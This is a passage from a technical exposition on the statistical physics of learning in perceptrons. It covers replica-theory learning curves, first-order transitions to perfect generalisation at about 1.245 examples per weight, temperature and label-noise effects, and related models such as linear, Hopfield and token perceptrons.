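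The Nishimori condition also gives the error of a better student, found by averaging the weight vectors of all fitting students. The averaged vector has overlap r with the teacher, and its squared length divided by N is q. The cosine of its angle to the teacher is therefore r/√q, which equals √r under the Nishimori condition. This averaged student makes the best possible predictions, but its weights are not ±1. Some published learning curves show its error and others show a Gibbs student's error, so two correct curves for the same model can differ noticeably.

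### Reading the transition from the entropy

On the branch where α rises with r̂, the equations give the following values. The annealed entropy is included for comparison.

| Load α | r | ε | Entropy φ | Annealed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.372 | 0.390 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.106 | 0.157 |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| 1.245 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.21 | −0.056 | 0.014 |
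| 1.492 | 0.89 | 0.15 | −0.084 | −0.013 |

At α = 1 with 100 weights, the exact entropy corresponds to about 40,000 students that fit a typical training set, while the average over training sets is more than six million.

The table leaves out the solution r = 1 with r̂ = ∞, which satisfies the equations at every load. It represents the teacher alone, so its entropy is ln 1 = 0. To find which solution describes a typical student, we can plot φ against r, choosing r̂ at each r to satisfy the tanh equation. The typical overlap is the value of r where the curve is highest.

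At low loads the curve has a broad hump at r < 1, dips below zero close to r = 1, and then climbs steeply to exactly zero at r = 1. As α grows, the top of the hump moves down and to the right, reaching zero at α ≈ 1.245. At this load the hump peaks at r ≈ 0.694 and the dip reaches about −0.05 near r = 0.98. Just below this load, a typical student that fits the examples has 15 per cent of its weights wrong and an error of 0.256, which drops to zero just above it. The averaged student's error drops to zero at the same load, but from about 0.19.

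The hump persists until α ≈ 1.492, where it merges with the dip. This value is the spinodal, the maximum load found above. For larger α, the curve rises all the way to r = 1.

Györgyi predicted the jump in 1990. Barbier and colleagues note in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) that this early work also located the spinodal but gave it no physical or algorithmic meaning. The entropy only determines which students exist, not how well real algorithms perform between 1.245 and 1.492.

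The jump comes later than α = 1 because most labels supply less than one bit. Each new label reduces the entropy by the uncertainty about that label, given all the earlier ones. The first label is equally likely to take either value, so it supplies a full bit. Later labels supply less, because the students that fit the earlier labels increasingly predict the same next label. Just before the jump, a new label supplies only about 0.57 bits. The 1.245N labels supply about 0.80 bits each on average, and together they supply exactly the N bits needed to identify a teacher.

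### Solutions that mislead

**Negative entropy.** The number of binary students that fit the data is an integer, so ln Z cannot be negative if any exist. A negative entropy φ therefore means that the replica solution does not describe typical students that fit the data. In the classic case, the storage problem with random labels, the entropy crosses zero at α ≈ 0.833, which is Krauth and Mézard's storage limit. Typical solutions at that load still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights. The calculated distance between them shrinks as the load grows and reaches zero at α = 4/π ≈ 1.27, but this cannot be the storage limit because N binary weights can't hold 1.27N bits.

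In the teacher-student model, the solution with r below 1 has negative entropy at every load α above 1.245. Arai, Ohzeki and Tanaka (2021), in *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations*, explain that replica symmetry is invalid for this metastable state. With the simplest correction to replica symmetry, the metastable state lasts until α ≈ 1.628 instead of 1.492. The jump at the critical load of 1.245 does not move, because the teacher, whose entropy is exactly zero, already dominates at higher loads. Published values of the spinodal, the load at which the metastable state disappears, therefore depend on the assumption used.

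This test does not work for the spherical perceptron. There Z is a volume, whose logarithm can be negative without anything being wrong.

A common way to compute a learning curve is to solve the equations at a small load α, raise α slightly, and use the old solution as the starting guess for the new one. For the binary perceptron, this produces a curve that stays smooth through the transition at α = 1.245 and jumps only at α = 1.492. Starting from r = 1 and lowering α also misses the transition. r = 1 remains a solution all the way down, so the student seems to generalise perfectly with almost no data. Both curves satisfy the equations at every point. To find the correct curve, one can start from several values of r at each load and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

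**Unstable replica symmetry.** A replica-symmetric solution can satisfy its own equations and still be wrong. The test is to let the overlaps q_ab differ slightly from one another and check whether the solution is stable. If it is unstable, the typical students form separate clusters, which a single value of q cannot describe. One-step replica symmetry breaking, the correction that Arai and colleagues mention, uses two values, one for pairs of students in the same cluster and a lower one for pairs in different clusters. If that solution is also unstable, more levels of symmetry breaking may be necessary.

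### An answer that broke the one-bit bound

Botelho, Mattos and Caticha (2000), in *Variational studies and replica symmetry breaking in the generalization problem*, found this instability when they looked for the best way to train a binary perceptron. Training usually minimises the number of errors on the examples. They instead searched for the quantity to minimise that would give the largest overlap with the teacher while keeping every weight at ±1. For continuous weights, this approach had already produced an optimal training rule without breaking replica symmetry.

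The best quantity was expected to have a single minimum, so the calculation lets q approach 1 as the temperature goes to zero. With replica symmetry, it gives a first-order transition to perfect generalisation at α = 0.53, less than half the load that a Gibbs student needs.

This violates the limit of one bit per label. With 100 weights, 53 labels can divide the teachers into at most 2^53 groups, with an average of at least 2^47 teachers per group. No training method can distinguish between teachers in the same group.

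A stability analysis showed that the replica-symmetric solution was unstable at every load above zero. Botelho and colleagues traced the instability to the requirement that q approach 1. The Nishimori condition did not rule out this instability, because students that minimise some other quantity are not random draws from the version space. The solution had q = 1 with r well below 1, while a Gibbs student must have q = r.

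At small loads, the wrong learning curve was numerically indistinguishable from the corrected one, so a plot of that region would not have revealed the error. It became obvious only because the predicted transition violated a bound that does not depend on the replica method. Comparing any predicted critical load with the number of bits needed to specify the teacher takes a minute and is worth doing before any stability analysis.

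One-step replica symmetry breaking made the results physically sensible. It gave a family of quantities instead of a single best one, and one of them reproduces the Gibbs student. Others generalise better than the Gibbs student at low loads but reach perfect generalisation at a higher load. Botelho and colleagues warned that even this solution might be only locally stable and not the correct one overall.

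### What mathematicians have proved

For the Gibbs student of a binary teacher, the replica formula is now a theorem. Barbier and colleagues proved it for generalised linear models, in which each output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, possibly with noise. They showed that the free entropy per weight converges to the value found, as described above, by minimising over r̂ for each overlap and then taking the highest point of the resulting curve. They also proved that the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher converges to the position of that highest point whenever it is unique, which it is at almost every load.

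The theorem has these conditions:

- The input components are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded third moment. Both Gaussian and ±1 inputs qualify.
- The teacher's weights are independent draws from a distribution with at least two possible values and a finite third moment. The result for the overlap needs all moments to be finite, as they are for ±1 weights.
- The output function is continuous almost everywhere, and its outputs do not have too heavy a tail. The perceptron's sign function jumps only at zero, so it qualifies.
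- Either the outputs are discrete, as they are here, or they contain at least a little Gaussian noise.
- The student knows the distribution of the teacher's weights and the rule that turns weighted sums into labels.

The last condition is the most restrictive. The proof relies on the Nishimori condition throughout, and Barbier and colleagues state that their formula does not hold without it. The theorem therefore does not cover a student at the wrong temperature, a student whose architecture differs from the teacher's, or a training rule like those Botelho and colleagues studied.

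The proof gradually transforms the perceptron into a collection of much simpler problems, each with a single unknown and some noise, and tracks how the free entropy changes. It never uses a fractional number of replicas. The technique comes from *The adaptive interpolation method* (2017), which also notes that Bayesian inference problems generally have replica-symmetric solutions.

Barbier and colleagues proved the formula but did not put rigorous error bounds on the numbers they calculated from it. They give the critical load as 1.249 and the spinodal as 1.493, while Lucibello and Malatesta give 1.245 and 1.492. The equations above support the lower value for the critical load, since the entropy at 1.249 is already negative, at about −0.002.

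An overlap of 1 in the limit means only that the fraction of wrong weights goes to zero, so a typical fitting student might still have a few wrong weights. The gap around the teacher, which Haussler and colleagues established, rules this out. A random fitting student whose error goes to zero must therefore be the teacher. If even one other student fitted the data, a random draw would miss the teacher at least half the time. Together, the two results show that above the critical load the teacher is almost certainly the only student that fits. Lyuu and Rivin established this only for loads above 1.448.

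### Random labels and isolated solutions

The storage problem took mathematicians much longer, even though its formula is simpler. With random labels there is no teacher and hence no Nishimori condition. Results for labels produced by a teacher don't carry over to random labels, because the two kinds of data differ statistically. At α = 1, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, is about 28 per cent longer with a teacher than with random labels. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, give this difference as one reason earlier proof techniques fail for the binary perceptron with random labels.

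Physicists had long predicted that a typical solution of the binary perceptron is isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires changing at least some fixed fraction of the weights. Gong and Li's own theorem, from October 2026, confirms this at every positive load. All but a fraction of about exp(−c√N) of the solutions are isolated, where c is a positive constant. As in Lyuu and Rivin's theorem, the √N comes from solutions that differ in a single weight.

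With a teacher, typical Gibbs students are isolated too, because the teacher has no fitting students nearby and a Gibbs student is statistically interchangeable with the teacher. At α = 1.2, for example, a typical Gibbs student disagrees with every other fitting student on at least about 12 per cent of inputs. Replica symmetry still holds, because these isolated students all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. It therefore does not imply that the version space is a single connected region.

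Mathematicians are still working on the replica-symmetric saddle-point equations. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) concerns whether they have only one solution. In the teacher-student model they have several, and the generalisation error jumps at 1.245, where the dominant solution changes.

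## How the transition moves with temperature

The critical load of 1.245 applies to students that fit every training example. At a temperature T above zero, a Gibbs student may make some training errors, which changes the load at which the transition occurs and, in some models, whether it occurs at all.

The annealed count needs only a small change. At T = 0, an example eliminates every student that gets it wrong. At higher temperatures, it multiplies such a student's contribution to the count by e^(−β), where β = 1/T. A student with generalisation error ε gets a random example wrong with probability ε, so on average each example multiplies its contribution by

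(1 − ε) + ε e^(−β) = 1 − (1 − e^(−β)) ε.

The exponent per weight is therefore

s(ε) + α ln(1 − (1 − e^(−β)) ε).

At T = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. The teacher makes no errors, so its exponent is zero at every temperature, and the transition again occurs at the load where the other maximum falls to zero. This condition gives the following values for the binary perceptron.

| T | Critical load α | αβ | ε just before the jump | Training error just before the jump | Spinodal load |
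|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | – | 0.25 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 9.10 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 11.10 |
| 10 | 17.56 | 1.76 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 21.49 |

Raising the temperature slightly above zero has little effect on the critical load, which is still only 1.48 at T = 0.25 because each error divides a student's Boltzmann weight by about 55. At high temperatures the critical load is close to 1.70T + 0.59, so a student needs many more examples to find the same teacher than it does at low temperatures.

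The training error of a typical student is e^(−β)ε/(1 − (1 − e^(−β))ε). At T = 0 it is zero on both sides of the transition. At T = 1 it drops from 12 per cent to zero as the load passes 2.43, so the transition can be detected from the training data alone.

These critical loads are all annealed estimates, so they are upper limits on the exact values. The gap between the annealed and exact values is 0.20 at T = 0. At high temperature, expanding the exact theory in powers of β gives a critical load of about 1.70T + 0.55, which is 0.04 below the annealed line. At T = 5, the gap is about half a per cent of the critical load.

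### The high-temperature limit

When β is small, 1 − e^(−β) is close to β, and the exponent simplifies to

s(ε) − αβε.

Load and temperature now appear only as the product αβ, so ten times the temperature requires ten times as many examples. The annealed average also becomes exact because, as Biehl explains, there are then so many examples that a student's training error almost equals its generalisation error on any training set. At T = 100, for instance, a binary perceptron with 1,000 weights reaches its transition at about 170,000 examples. A student with ε = 0.3 gets about 51,000 of them wrong, give or take 190.

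For the binary perceptron, the exponent is H2(r) − αβ arccos(r)/π, where H2(r) is again the binary entropy of (1 + r)/2. Its slope is zero when

αβ = π √(1 − r²) artanh(r),

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The right-hand side climbs from zero at r = 0 to a maximum of 2.08 at r ≈ 0.83, then falls back to zero at r = 1. For any αβ below 2.08 there are thus two solutions. The one with the smaller r is the typical wrong student, and the other is the dip that separates it from the teacher. They merge at αβ ≈ 2.08, which is the spinodal.

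The transition comes earlier, at αβ ≈ 1.696, where the typical wrong student's exponent reaches zero. The error then jumps from 0.30 to 0. Biehl and Kinzel both give the critical value as 1.69.

The spherical perceptron has no jump in this limit either. Biehl's formula for its overlap is

r = αβ/√((αβ)² + π²),

which rises smoothly and gives an error of exactly a quarter at αβ = π. For large αβ the error is about 1/(αβ). The zero-temperature theory has the same inverse dependence on the load, but the high-temperature limit cannot supply the correct prefactor of 0.625.

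This limit is a convenient first test of a new architecture because it requires only the entropy and a formula for the error. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) calls it a convenient way to explore a two-layer network whose output is proportional to the sum of its hidden units. Biehl says that more elaborate calculations very often confirm the limit's qualitative results. However, the limit can miss a transition that exists only at low temperature, as it does for the linear output described below.

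### Coexisting states

According to the annealed formula, for a binary perceptron with the load fixed at five examples per weight, a typical student is identical to the teacher at any temperature below about 2.57. Above that temperature, the generalisation error jumps to about 0.29. Between T ≈ 2.04 and T ≈ 2.57, the poorly generalising state is metastable, so a student that starts in it may stay there for a long time.

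The teacher stays locally stable however high the temperature. With 10,000 weights and 50,000 examples, a student with one wrong weight makes about 320 training errors. At T = 2.5 these errors reduce its contribution by a factor of more than 10^45, and there are only 10,000 such students to offset the reduction. The number of errors grows as √N, so in the thermodynamic limit the combined contribution of the teacher's nearest neighbours is negligible at any finite temperature. This is why the jump to perfect generalisation occurs at every temperature, as Seung and colleagues found in 1991.

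The side of the critical line the system is on determines whether the student or the teacher's neighbourhood is metastable, so a simulation can show hysteresis. If the load increases slowly, the error stays high beyond the critical load, and if the load then decreases, the error stays at zero even below the critical load. Biehl and Kinzel both describe such effects, and Biehl notes that Monte Carlo simulations have produced them.

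Hysteresis is stronger in larger networks. At the high-temperature transition, a student that changes one weight at a time must pass through overlaps near 0.96 to reach the teacher. Such students are less probable than either stable state by a factor of about e^(0.055N), where N is the number of weights. This factor is around 250 for 100 weights and 10^24 for 1,000. A small network will therefore cross in an ordinary simulation, while a larger one will in practice stay in its current state until the spinodal, where the barrier between the states disappears.

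At low temperature, the metastable state can become a spin glass, in which the student freezes into one of many very different weight vectors with similar numbers of training errors, separated by high barriers. The state's entropy, the logarithm of the number of students it contains, is the exponent plus β times the number of training errors, all per weight. As the temperature falls, this formula can give a negative entropy, which is impossible for a set of binary students, and the student freezes. In the annealed approximation, the spin glass first appears at T ≈ 0.4, close to the spinodal, and extends to smaller loads as T falls.

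Sompolinsky and colleagues reported in 1990 that perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin glass at intermediate loads. In the phase diagram of the binary perceptron, generalisation is poor at low load or high temperature and perfect at high load or low temperature. The poor state survives in a strip next to the boundary between these regions, and the cold end of the strip is glassy. Slow cooling can therefore fail to reach the teacher, and Botelho and colleagues note that simulated annealing, which gradually lowers the temperature during training, does fail when the cooling rate is constant.

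### Replacing the sign with a linear output

Binary weights alone do not guarantee a transition at every temperature. Suppose the teacher and student keep their ±1 weights but output the weighted sum w · x/√N instead of its sign. The training penalty is then half the squared difference between the two outputs, and its average over new inputs, 1 − r, replaces ε.

For a random input, the difference between the outputs is Gaussian with variance 2(1 − r). Averaging exp(−β × penalty) over it gives 1/√(1 + 2β(1 − r)) per example. The typical overlap therefore minimises

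(α/2) ln(1 + 2β(1 − r)) − H2(r),

and its slope vanishes when

α = artanh(r) (T + 2(1 − r)).

If the right-hand side always increases with the overlap r, each load α has one solution and learning is smooth. If it rises, falls and rises again, some loads have three solutions and the overlap jumps. The two cases meet where the slope and curvature of the right-hand side are both zero, at T ≈ 0.40, α ≈ 0.88 and r ≈ 0.83. There is no transition above this temperature.

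At T = 0.2, for example, the overlap jumps from 0.44 to 0.995 at α ≈ 0.63, and the fraction of wrong weights drops from 28 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. As the temperature rises, the jump shrinks and moves to higher loads until it disappears at α ≈ 0.88, just as the difference between liquid and vapour disappears at a critical point. As T approaches zero, the critical load also goes to zero, though only logarithmically, because a real-valued output can carry far more than one bit.

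In the high-temperature limit, this model has r = tanh(αβ). This curve is smooth, so testing only in that limit would show no transition.

The two outputs behave differently because one wrong weight affects the training error by different amounts. With a sign output, it causes about 0.64α√N additional training errors, which grows without bound as the network gets larger. With a linear output, it shifts every prediction slightly and increases the total penalty by only about 2α, whatever the size of the network, so at any positive temperature a small fraction of the weights, about e^(−2αβ) at high load, will be wrong. This agrees with Seung and colleagues, who found in 1991 that the error decays exponentially beyond the transition. Because the calculation is annealed and the temperature is low, the end point at T ≈ 0.40 and α ≈ 0.88 is only an estimate.

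Martin and Mahoney, who treat early stopping of a deep network as a rise in temperature, suggest that a sharp transition may disappear above some critical temperature. The transition does disappear with the linear output, but not with the sign output. Whether it disappears in a new model depends on the model's output and the source of its labels, as well as its weights. Meir and Fontanari (1992), in *Learning from examples in weight-constrained neural networks*, found three qualitatively different behaviours in single-layer networks with discrete weights, depending on the architecture and the source of the examples.

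### When some labels are wrong

So far, a student's errors have always been its own fault. Suppose now that the teacher's labels are flipped at random with probability p. A student with error ε then disagrees with a training label with probability p + (1 − 2p)ε. In the high-temperature limit, the constant p affects all students equally, and the exponent becomes, apart from that constant,

s(ε) − αβ(1 − 2p)ε.

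Wrong labels therefore have the same effect as a smaller load. The binary perceptron still jumps to perfect generalisation, at αβ(1 − 2p) ≈ 1.70, where p is the fraction of wrong labels. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a student at high temperature needs 25 per cent more examples to reach the transition. Beyond it, the student reproduces the teacher exactly but has a training error of 10 per cent, because it disagrees with every flipped label.

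At low temperature the annealed count becomes unreliable. With 100 examples and p = 0.1, the teacher fits all the labels only if none is flipped, which happens in about one training set in 38,000. At T = 0, these rare clean sets supply the teacher's entire contribution to the average, because in a typical set the teacher gets some labels wrong. This is an example of a general weakness of the annealed count when no student can reproduce the rule. In 1992, Seung and colleagues found that the high-temperature theory generally gives the wrong shape of learning curve for such rules too.

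They also found two effects that one would not expect from the simple realisable case. Raising the temperature can reduce the generalisation error, and the spin glass can be a genuine phase instead of a metastable one. If no student fits the data perfectly, many very different students may make close to the fewest possible training errors.

### How heat can help

Schottky and Krey (1997) examined the benefit of heat in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, which also covers the spherical perceptron. Its teacher flips each label with probability

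p = 1/(1 + e^(1/T\*)),

which defines a teacher temperature T\*. A temperature of 1 corresponds to 27 per cent wrong labels and a temperature of 0.455 to 10 per cent. The definition is convenient because each additional disagreement between a possible teacher and the labels makes that teacher less probable by exactly e^(−1/T\*). A Gibbs student at T = T\* is therefore a correct draw from the posterior distribution, and the Nishimori condition q = r holds again, as it does at T = 0 when the labels are clean.

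To see how errors can help, Schottky and Krey surveyed a perceptron with 10 weights and 20 examples, 5 of them with flipped labels. They drew many random students and recorded how many training labels each got wrong and how often it disagreed with the teacher's true answers. In a typical survey, 215 students fitted all 20 labels and so gave wrong answers on the 5 flipped examples.

They then looked at students with exactly one training error. The error either corrects one of the 5 flipped labels or contradicts one of the 15 correct ones. If every label were equally likely to be involved, contradicting a correct one would be three times as common, but 1,746 students corrected a flipped label and only 1,146 contradicted a correct one. The region of weight space where a student corrects a given wrong label is thus much larger, on average, than the region where it contradicts a given correct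 one. Allowing a few errors moves the typical student towards the teacher, but allowing many admits students that overlap little with it. In this small system, the overlap was highest at T ≈ 0.4.

#### One student or an average of many

The best temperature depends on how one uses the fitting students. For the spherical perceptron with output noise, Schottky and Krey found that the averaged student's overlap with the teacher, r/√q, is greatest at T = T\*, where this student matches the best possible predictions. The maximum is flat, so a moderate error in estimating the noise lowers this overlap only slightly.

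A single Gibbs student does better somewhat below T\* than at T\*. Its overlap r is the averaged student's overlap multiplied by √q. The averaged student's overlap peaks at T\*, so it hardly changes just below that temperature, but q increases as the students become more alike. As the temperature falls below T\*, r therefore continues to rise at first.

When the teacher's temperature T\* is 1, the best temperature for a single student approaches 0.605 at large loads. For other values of T\* from 0.2 to 2, it is also about 0.6 T\*. At small loads the best temperature is zero. Schottky and Krey find that for T\* = 1, a nonzero student temperature begins to help at a load α of about 0.6. Their plotted curves show a maximum at α = 2 and α = 5 but none at α = 1, so any gain just above α = 0.6 must be slight.

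The gain from heating is also smaller than replica symmetry suggests. At α = 5 and T\* = 1, no spherical student can fit all the labels. Near T = 0, the students with the fewest errors form separate clusters, each misclassifying a different set of examples. Students between the clusters make more errors, but as the temperature rises they become probable enough to connect the clusters. Replica symmetry is correct at the best temperature, T ≈ 0.35, but fails below about 0.27. An earlier replica-symmetric calculation by Györgyi, for a similar model, predicted a large benefit from heating a very cold student. With one-step replica symmetry breaking, the cold student's overlap is almost as high as at the best temperature. At α = 2, where the labels can still be fitted perfectly, the benefit is not an artefact of assuming replica symmetry.

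#### The cost of noise

Even a student at the teacher's temperature needs more data with noisy labels than with clean ones. For a spherical perceptron at small loads, Schottky and Krey found that label noise multiplies the effective load by (1 − 2p)², where p is the fraction of wrong labels. One factor of 1 − 2p comes from the flipped labels and the other from the student's own tolerance of errors. With 27 per cent wrong labels, the student needs about 4.7 times as many examples to reach the same overlap. At large loads this multiple is a little higher, but the error still falls as 1/α.

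If noise in the inputs disturbs the teacher's weighted sum before it takes the sign, the error falls only as 1/√α, more slowly than with output noise. Input noise mostly flips the labels of inputs close to the teacher's boundary, which are the ones a nearly perfect student still needs to learn from. At small loads, however, a small amount of input noise raises the error much less than output noise that flips the same proportion of labels.

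The tolerance for a wrong noise estimate also depends on the training method. Copelli (1997) studied multilayer networks that learn on-line, seeing each example once and then discarding it. In these networks, misjudging the noise level can partly or even completely destroy the ability to generalise.

### Matching the teacher's temperature

In the 2024/2025 doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault shows how a mismatch between student and teacher moves a first-order transition in dense Hopfield networks, which are associative memories whose neurons interact in groups of k instead of only in pairs. The teacher has a hidden pattern of N values of ±1 and generates noisy examples at temperature T\*. The student knows the type of network and tries to infer the pattern at its own temperature T. The pattern corresponds to the weights of a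 binary perceptron, but the examples have no labels, and for k of 3 or more their number must grow as N^(k − 1).

At sufficiently high T\*, each example on its own has practically no overlap with the pattern. The student must combine many of them, and for k of 3 or more its overlap with the pattern jumps from zero at a critical load. For k = 2 the transition is continuous. When k is very large, Thériault's condition for the jump can be rearranged into a simple formula for the critical load,

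α = ln 2/(ββ\* − β²/2), with β\* = 1/T\*,

where α is the number of examples multiplied by k!/N^(k − 1). The load is lowest when the temperatures match, at 2 ln 2 × T\*². A student at twice the teacher's temperature needs a third more examples. If it is much hotter still, the critical load grows in proportion to T, as it does for the perceptron.

The formula also predicts a higher critical load when the student is colder than the teacher, but it is unreliable there because the entropy of the competing state becomes negative. In Thériault's phase diagrams for k = 3 and k = 4, a student that is too cold can copy one of the examples, noise included, when it has few of them, and settle into a spin glass unrelated to the pattern when it has more. These diagrams assume replica symmetry, which Thériault does not expect to be exact when the temperatures differ, and one of the predicted boundaries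 is visibly misplaced. The need for extra examples is therefore better established for a student that is too hot than for one that is too cold.

Schottky and Krey give a more general argument for networks whose error stays at 0.5 up to a critical load. At the matching temperature, T = T\*, the Gibbs distribution is the correct posterior, and below the critical load even the best prediction based on it is no better than a guess. No other temperature can improve on that prediction, so none can lower the critical load. For the binary perceptron with clean labels, T\* is zero, which is also where the annealed critical load is lowest.

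Thériault checked the predictions for k = 3 with Monte Carlo simulations of 512 neurons and 100 student patterns, using about 44,000 examples per unit of α. The overlaps agreed well with the theory, and the remaining differences shrank as the network grew. But the simulations reached the state that recovers the pattern only when they started close to it. Thériault expects a student that starts from a random pattern to stay stuck at zero overlap, even at loads where the correct pattern is the dominant state.

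## Single-layer models with smooth, partial and complete jumps

Binary weights with a sign output give a jump to perfect generalisation at every temperature. With the same weights and a linear output, the overlap jumps only at temperatures below about 0.40, and it stays below 1 at any positive temperature. The type of transition therefore depends on both the weights and the output rule. For a student with the teacher's architecture at T = 0, checking each end of the overlap scale usually shows which type to expect.

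Whether zero overlap is stable depends on how the probability of agreement, 1 − ε, grows when the overlap r is small. With a sign output, it grows in proportion to r, so even the first examples increase the overlap. If it grows only as r², the entropy, which falls as r², can keep the overlap at zero until the load is large enough. If it grows as r³ or a higher power, zero overlap stays locally stable at every load, and the student can leave it only by a jump.

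The overlap r can reach 1 only if the data can outweigh the shortage of students near the teacher. With continuous weights, the entropy per weight falls to minus infinity as r approaches 1, roughly as ½ ln(1 − r). Labels of ±1 cannot make up for this, because each label at most doubles a perfect student's chance of fitting the data relative to a random guesser's. The overlap therefore stays below 1 at any finite load. With binary weights, the entropy falls only to zero, so a finite number of examples per weight can single out the teacher.

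### Continuous weights and a linear output

Real-valued labels can determine the teacher's weights exactly even when those weights are continuous. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, studied a student and teacher whose output is the weighted sum w · x/√N itself. They calculated how the student learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels. They measured generalisation by the average squared difference on new inputs, which equals |w − w\*|²/N. If the student's weights all start at zero, this error starts at 1 and, after long training, falls to 1 − α for α < 1 and to zero for α > 1.

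The result follows from counting equations. Each label gives one linear equation for the N weights, so P examples fix the weights in P directions. In the other N − P directions, the student keeps its initial weights. Once P reaches N, no free directions remain and the student's weights must equal the teacher's.

If the initial weights are random and as large as the teacher's, the final squared error is 2(1 − α), so the overlap is r = α. A Gibbs student has the same overlap. The overlap grows linearly with α, reaches 1 at α = 1 and stays there, so the transition is continuous. If we compare only the signs of the two outputs, the error is ε = arccos(α)/π, which is 0.14 at α = 0.9, 0.045 at α = 0.99 and zero at α = 1. This error is also continuous, but its curve becomes vertical at α = 1, so a plot can easily look as if it has a jump there.

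The annealed count gives the right critical load here. At zero temperature, each example multiplies the contribution of students at overlap r by a factor proportional to 1/√(1 − r). Combined with the entropy, this adds a term ((1 − α)/2) ln(1 − r) to the exponent. Below α = 1 the term suppresses the contribution of students near the teacher, and above α = 1 it grows without limit as r approaches 1. The estimated overlap, α/(2 − α), is too low at intermediate loads but reaches 1 at exactly α = 1.

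Training becomes very slow near the transition at α = 1. Gradient descent corrects the student's error in each direction at a rate that depends on how strongly the training inputs vary in that direction. Krogh and Hertz showed that the slowest of these rates is (√α − 1)², so the training time grows as 1/(√α − 1)². In their units it is about 6 at α = 2, 100 at α = 1.21 and 10,000 at α = 1.02. It grows in the same way as α approaches 1 from below. At α = 1, the squared error falls only as 1/√t, so halving it requires four times as much training time. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Unlike the trapping near a first-order transition, it involves no barrier between the student and the teacher, and solving the N equations directly would avoid the delay.

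### The interpolation peak

Random noise in the weight updates changes this transition. Krogh and Hertz found that, above α = 1, the noise adds a squared error that grows without bound as α falls towards 1. Integrating over their distribution of learning rates gives T/(α − 1) for this extra error, where T is the strength of the noise. Below α = 1 the error never settles, because the weights drift in directions that the data don't constrain.

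Noise in the labels has a similar effect, but it produces a peak with two sides. Suppose each label contains random noise of variance σ², while the teacher's own output has variance 1. A student that starts from zero and trains to the end then has a squared error of

1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1.

With σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 at α = 0.5, rises to 1.0 at α = 0.9, diverges at α = 1, then falls to 1.0 at α = 1.1 and 0.1 at α = 2. Near α = 1 the inputs barely vary in some directions, so the student needs large weights there to reproduce the noise in the labels. These weights cause large errors on new inputs.

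Machine-learning researchers usually meet this peak while varying the size of the network, and call the resulting curve double descent. With 1,000 such examples, a linear student has a squared error of 0.10 with 500 weights, 0.90 with 900, 1.09 with 1,100 and 0.53 with 1,500. The error falls for the second time once the student has more weights than examples. (In this model it eventually rises again, because the teacher also gains weights.)

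The peak marks the load above which the student can no longer fit noisy labels exactly. Its training error is zero below α = 1, and its average squared training error is σ²(1 − 1/α) above. In this respect the peak resembles the storage limit for random labels more than the binary perceptron's jump, where the training error is zero on both sides. The squared training error has a single minimum, or a flat, connected set of minima when α < 1, so the peak also involves no competition between two states, no metastable branch and no hysteresis.

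Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. Krogh and Hertz showed that this limits the training time even at α = 1, because it adds a constant to every learning rate. It also removes the peak in the error if its strength matches the noise. With σ² = 0.1 and a matching penalty, the squared error is 0.57 at α = 0.5, 0.27 at α = 1 and 0.08 at α = 2, with no sign of the transition. By contrast, the binary perceptron's error has a first-order jump at α ≈ 1.245 even for the averaged student, which makes the best possible predictions from the data.

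### Labels that are directions

Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, studied a model that includes both kinds of label. Its input is a sequence of N tokens, such as words, each represented by a vector of d numbers. The student multiplies each token's vector by a separate d × d matrix of continuous weights and adds the results to get an output vector.

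In one version, the label is the direction of the teacher's output vector. A direction in d dimensions gives d − 1 linear equations, and the student has Nd² weights, so it should need about Nd²/(d − 1) examples. Bocchi and colleagues confirm with a replica calculation that the student recovers the teacher exactly above this number, which they compare to the threshold of the linear perceptron. In examples per weight, the critical load is 1/(d − 1), or about 0.11 for d = 10. For d = 1, the direction is only a sign and gives no equations, so the threshold is infinite, as expected for the spherical perceptron.

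Recovery should be continuous here too. The equations confine the student to a space whose dimension shrinks to zero relative to N at the threshold. Each example also requires the student's output to point the right way along the given line, which acts like an ordinary ±1 label in the remaining space. Since the number of examples stays proportional to N, the number of examples per remaining dimension grows without limit, and the error falls smoothly to zero.

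In the other version, the label is the nearest vector in a fixed vocabulary. It identifies only the region containing the teacher's output, so each example gives inequalities, as in the classical perceptron. With continuous weights, such labels cannot determine the teacher exactly at a finite load. Bocchi and colleagues find instead that the best possible student first learns the directions in which the vocabulary varies most.

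### A partial jump from a periodic output

Continuous weights and ±1 labels rule out a jump to zero error, but they still allow a jump to a smaller one. In the quantum perceptron of Benatti and colleagues, the output is

sgn(sin(λh)), with h = w · x/√N,

where λ is the frequency. The boundary is now a set of parallel planes instead of a single one, and they divide the inputs into stripes of width π/λ in h with alternating labels. When λ is very small, nearly all inputs fall into the two stripes next to h = 0 and the model is the ordinary spherical perceptron. At λ = 3 the stripes are about 1.05 wide, while h typically varies by about 1 from input to input.

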